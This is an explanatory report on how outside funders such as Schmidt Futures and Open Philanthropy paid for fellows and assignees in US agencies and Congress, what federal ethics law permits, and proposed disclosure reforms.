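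Many assignments involve little or no outside money, because the agency often repays the home institution for the assignee's salary. Critics worry about cases where the salary comes from a nonprofit funded by a wealthy investor in AI. They have focused on two such investors, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

### Eric Schmidt and the White House science office

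In March 2022 Politico reported that Eric Schmidt's money had helped pay staff at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The money came from Schmidt Futures, which calls itself philanthropic but is legally a company, so it cannot be the home institution for an IPA assignment. Schmidt Futures funded the Day One Project, the program behind the Federation of American Scientists' Talent Hub for agency fellows.

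The best-known case is that of Marc Aidinoff, a former adviser to Joe Biden. In a letter to OSTP, Grassley (2023) quotes an August 2021 White House email obtained by Politico. In it, an OSTP official wrote that the Department of Energy had "secured Schmidt Futures as a funding source" for Aidinoff, who would join OSTP as a Day One fellow. Six weeks into the fellowship, Aidinoff became OSTP's acting chief of staff and the outside funding ended.

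Some of OSTP's lawyers were uneasy about Schmidt's role. They urged another staff member to withdraw from a fellowship that Schmidt Futures funded, according to *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022), an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center. Rachel Wallace, then OSTP's general counsel, later filed a whistleblower complaint, the Tech Transparency Project reports. Schmidt had invested in several AI companies, including the defense contractor Rebellion Defense.

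Schmidt Futures' *Statement on Science Funding* (2022) denied any undue influence. It described the company as one of 20 contributors to a fund that a neutral party distributed according to agencies' needs. Schmidt Futures said it had no control over appointments or policies. InfluenceWatch's *Federation of American Scientists*, a profile by a conservative watchdog, reports that the company's spokesperson put its share of the Day One Project's money at no more than 30 percent. If the share was near 30 percent, "one of 20" understates the company's importance, since 20 equal donors would give 5 percent each.

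The Aidinoff email also fits poorly with the description of a neutral fund, because it links a particular donor to a particular person. However, it describes a federal department finding the money and does not show Schmidt Futures proposing a candidate.

In December 2022 Politico reported that Schmidt had helped fund the salaries of more than two dozen Biden administration officials through the federation. The Tech Transparency Project counted at least 24 fellows, at agencies including the Energy and Education Departments and the Federal Trade Commission. One fellow at the General Services Administration also appeared on Schmidt Futures' staff page during the fellowship. The project found many overlaps between fellows' work and Schmidt's investments, but it did not identify any decision that a fellow had changed to benefit him.

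Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, began a review in January 2023 with letters to ten departments, agencies and offices. He asked OSTP for a list of its assignees, their agreements, its communications with Schmidt's organizations and an explanation of how it checked for conflicts of interest. At the time, COSSA, an association of social science organizations, questioned in *Sen. Chuck Grassley Seeking Information on Science Fellows* whether the inquiry would get far in a Senate that Democrats controlled. Grassley does not appear to have published any findings.

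### Open Philanthropy and Horizon

The second controversy began in October 2023, when Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It concerned Horizon, the fellowship nonprofit, and Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gets most of its money from Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to the Washington Examiner.

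Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became Horizon's first group of fellows. The Washington Examiner later reported that Good Ventures, another of the couple's organizations, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on money from individual donors, has given Horizon millions more.

The couple also had ties to AI companies. Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz joined Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has specific policy interests, and he called Horizon's arrangement a conflict of interest. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure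 of who was behind the fellows. He compared the arrangement to a pro-Israel lobby funding foreign policy experts in congressional offices through a foundation that appeared independent.

Two computer scientists worried more about Open Philanthropy's ideas than its investments. Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, argued that the funder's emphasis on existential danger would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and threats to privacy. She also expected that licensing advanced AI would entrench the few companies able to comply. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University saw "the same playbook" as Schmidt's, and thought lawmakers might adopt the network's preferred policies without knowing about the conflicts of interest.

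Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's executive director, replied that the fellowship did not pursue particular policy goals, screen applicants for their views on long-term AI risk or direct fellows to particular congressional offices. He said Horizon now operated independently of Open Philanthropy, but did not say how much of its money still came from the foundation. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, said the foundation had played no active part in screening, training or placing fellows, and that it also funded people who did not share its concerns about catastrophic risk. In his view, rules aimed at the most powerful models would burden large companies and give smaller ones an advantage.

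Zwetsloot's claim about screening needs some qualification. In an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks and the long-term effects of technology. It also said the program valued ideological diversity and did not expect candidates to hold a particular worldview. This suggests that the early program sought people interested in its funder's subjects, but not necessarily people who agreed with the funder's policies.

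Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic into philanthropy. In 2025 he transferred his stake, then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity. This weakens the argument that he funded fellows to enrich himself, but it does not answer Raji and Venkatasubramanian, because a donor with no financial motive can still give one view of AI risk far more support in Washington than its rivals receive.

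### Whether the Act covers congressional fellows

Politico also reported, apparently incorrectly, that the IPA lets nonprofits such as Horizon pay fellows working on Capitol Hill. Fortune's *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) repeated the claim.

The official text of the Act, in govinfo's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, defines "Federal agency" to include some bodies that serve Congress, such as the Library of Congress, but not the House, the Senate, their committees or members' offices. OPM can add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch. A senator's personal office is not much like the Library of Congress, so OPM probably cannot add it. Unless OPM has decided otherwise, congressional fellowships must have another legal basis, such as the rules of each chamber.

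The error matters because most of Politico's evidence about what fellows did concerned Congress. Two Horizon fellows attended a closed Senate forum on AI, and an Open Philanthropy web page said fellows would help draft legislation. For agencies, Politico reported only that current or former fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. It did not describe their duties or show that they were IPA assignees.

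### Later criticism of agency staffing

In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, began investigating the agencies carrying out President Biden's executive order on AI. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin. Officials* announced his letters to the Commerce and Transportation Departments, the Federal Trade Commission and the National Science Foundation. Cruz noted that agencies had completed more than 100 required actions after hiring only 150 people for AI roles, and asked whether assignees paid for by outside funders had done some of the work.

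This was a reasonable question, but Cruz went further and wrote that large AI companies were "influencing the Biden administration's AI policy from the inside". His examples were money from Schmidt and Moskovitz, who both made their fortunes in technology. Neither example showed an AI company paying an assignee.

In 2025 and 2026 the criticism shifted to export controls on advanced chips. The Washington Examiner found a Horizon profile of a fellow at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that administers those controls. The fellow had studied how export controls could reduce combined AI and biological risks. Horizon responded that it takes no policy positions, that its fellows and donors hold a range of political views, and that host organizations decide what fellows do.

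The Examiner's April 2026 report on Benjamin Buchanan's time at the White House is more useful because it draws on records of an actual IPA assignment. Buchanan's think tank, Georgetown's CSET, received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits during the assignment, but the government reimbursed the university every month, so Open Philanthropy's grants to CSET did not pay for his White House work.

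Buchanan helped design the restrictions on chip exports to China. Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested, urged the Trump administration in a 2025 letter to keep the controls. Buchanan told the Examiner that he had followed all ethics rules and had answered only to President Biden and senior White House staff. The Examiner acknowledged that his ties to CSET do not mean its donors dictated his views. Anthropic's letter came after Buchanan's work and shows that the company agreed with the policy, but this is weak evidence that Anthropic or Moskovitz caused the policy.

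### What ethics law forbids

Federal employees generally may not accept a salary for their government work from anyone but the government. This ban, in section 209 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, also applies to IPA assignees whose home institutions pay them. But Cui and colleagues explain that cost-sharing does not violate the ban, because the IPA authorizes the arrangement. The Office of Government Ethics, which interprets these rules for the executive branch, agrees. A donor who separately paid an assignee a bonus for government work would probably still violate the ban.

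Section 208 bars employees from participating personally and substantially in a "particular matter" in which they have a financial interest. Certain other parties' financial interests, including those of an organization that employs them, also count as their own. An assignee still works for the home institution, so the institution's financial interests count as the assignee's own.

Section 208 does not cover a donor's financial interests merely because the donor gives money to the assignee's home institution. Suppose a think tank analyst takes an assignment at CAISI, the federal center that tests AI models, and half the think tank's budget comes from a foundation whose founder owns shares in an AI developer. Section 208 bars the analyst from helping decide whether CAISI gives the think tank a contract, but it would not normally stop the analyst from testing the developer's model, even if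 a good result could make the founder richer.

An assignee may have to stay out of matters affecting a donor's finances if the donor also employs them or is negotiating to hire them. This might have applied to the fellow who was reportedly on Schmidt Futures' staff while working at the General Services Administration. Separate impartiality rules also let an ethics official remove an employee from a case involving a major donor, but the decision is left to the official's judgment.

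Section 208 also leaves room for general policy work, because it applies only to a "particular matter," one that focuses on specific people or organizations, or on a small, identifiable group of them. Broad choices about national AI policy are not particular matters, but a rule aimed at a handful of AI developers might count as one. A further exemption lets academics on full-time leave from a university help write a generally applicable rule even if it affects the university's finances. Part-time assignees do not qualify because they are not on leave, and neither do employees of an independent think tank.

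Sections 203 and 205 also limit how assignees can represent others to the government. An assignee generally may not argue for the home institution to receive a federal grant, even without extra pay. The limits are looser for people who serve the government for only a small number of days.

Some assignees must file a public financial disclosure report and others a confidential one, depending more on the position than on the person. An assignee detailed to duties created for a single project usually does not have to file publicly, though the Office of Government Ethics can require it if the job is equivalent to a senior post. These reports cover the assignee's finances and would not normally reveal who funds the home institution.

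Whether an assignee may make binding decisions is less clear. Guidance from the White House budget office reserves some functions, such as setting agency policy and choosing who receives grants, for federal employees. Cui and colleagues think this limit does not apply to IPA assignees, but the health department applies it to assignees on detail. Cui and colleagues say that where the limit applies, a federal supervisor can satisfy it by reviewing the assignee's recommendations and making the final decision.

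### Two documented conflicts

Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, have found assignees in positions that affected their home institutions. Cui and colleagues describe two cases, neither involving AI.

The first involved a manager from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory who was assigned to a Pentagon office for nuclear, chemical and biological defense. The Defense Department paid the manager's salary in fiscal year 1993, and Livermore paid it after that. In fiscal years 1995 and 1996, the manager directed $40.8 million in purchases to particular contractors, including about $11 million to Livermore. The office sought a conflict-of-interest waiver only after the manager had started work, and the Defense Department's inspector general concluded in 1997 that the office should have obtained one beforehand.

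At the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), an assignee served from 2011 to 2014 as a deputy assistant secretary in the office responsible for public housing. She was also deputy director of a nonprofit that represented organizations the office regulated, and her division developed the regulations. In 2015, HUD's inspector general called this an "inherent conflict of interest."

In both cases the conflict came from the home institution, which section 208 covers, and the agencies could have avoided it by applying existing law before the assignment began. Better enforcement of section 208 would do little about the situation critics describe in AI, where the concern is a donor to the home institution.

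### How much influence the evidence shows

Funders' influence is clearest in who is available to agencies. They decide which fellowships exist and which fields those fellowships cover, and they can provide a candidate at no cost to an agency that has no money for another salary. The agency still decides whether to accept the candidate, but it may never meet equally good candidates who lack a sponsor.

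Funders can also have this influence without paying for an assignment. Open Philanthropy's money helped build CSET, where both Buchanan and Jason Matheny, the official who hired him, had worked. The government paid for Buchanan's assignment, so a ban on outside pay for assignees would not have prevented it.

There is less evidence on whether funders influence what agencies work on. The Horizon fellow's research on AI and biological risk matched Open Philanthropy's interests, but the bureau already handled export controls. One project is not enough to tell whether the fellow brought the subject to the bureau or the bureau wanted someone to study it. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which recommends Horizon to donors, argues that technical knowledge can protect against both too much and too little regulation. This is plausible, but experts' views about which risks deserve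 attention may also affect their advice.

The evidence that outside funders influence agencies' decisions is even weaker. The Livermore case comes closest, because an assignee directed money to the institution paying their salary. The inspector general identified a potential conflict of interest but did not find that another contractor should have received the work. No comparable case involving AI has become public, but this is only weak evidence that none exists, because agencies publish so little about their assignees that outsiders would struggle to find one.

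### Proposed remedies

Cui and colleagues recommend that OPM publish a yearly report with the number of assignees and the average share of costs that each side pays. It would also name senior assignees, such as those in jobs equivalent to GS-15 (the top General Schedule grade) or above, and list their positions, home institutions and pay arrangements. Journalists and senators now have to piece this information together from records requests and leaked emails.

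The report would have made Buchanan's arrangement easy to check. It would have revealed less about a Day One fellow whose home institution was the Federation of American Scientists, because it would not have named Schmidt Futures. To meet Skaggs's demand for full disclosure, OPM would also have to require the names of any donors who paid for a particular assignment or funded a large share of the home institution's budget. Agencies could collect these names when they negotiate the agreement. The extra work would be modest if the rule covered only senior posts.

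The second proposal is that the head of the department personally approve an assignment to a senior post, partly for constitutional reasons. Someone who holds a continuing government position and exercises significant authority may count as an "officer", and the Constitution allows only the president, the courts or the head of a department to appoint even lower-ranking officers. Some departments let much more junior officials approve IPA assignments. At the US Geological Survey, part of the Interior Department, office chiefs can approve them.

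Cui and colleagues would require a department head's approval only for the few assignees who might be officers, because sending every data scientist's agreement to a cabinet secretary would cause long delays. This approval would make a politically accountable official responsible for the choice. But a department head could approve an assignment from the standard agreement alone without learning who funds the home institution, so the file would also need to include the donor information.
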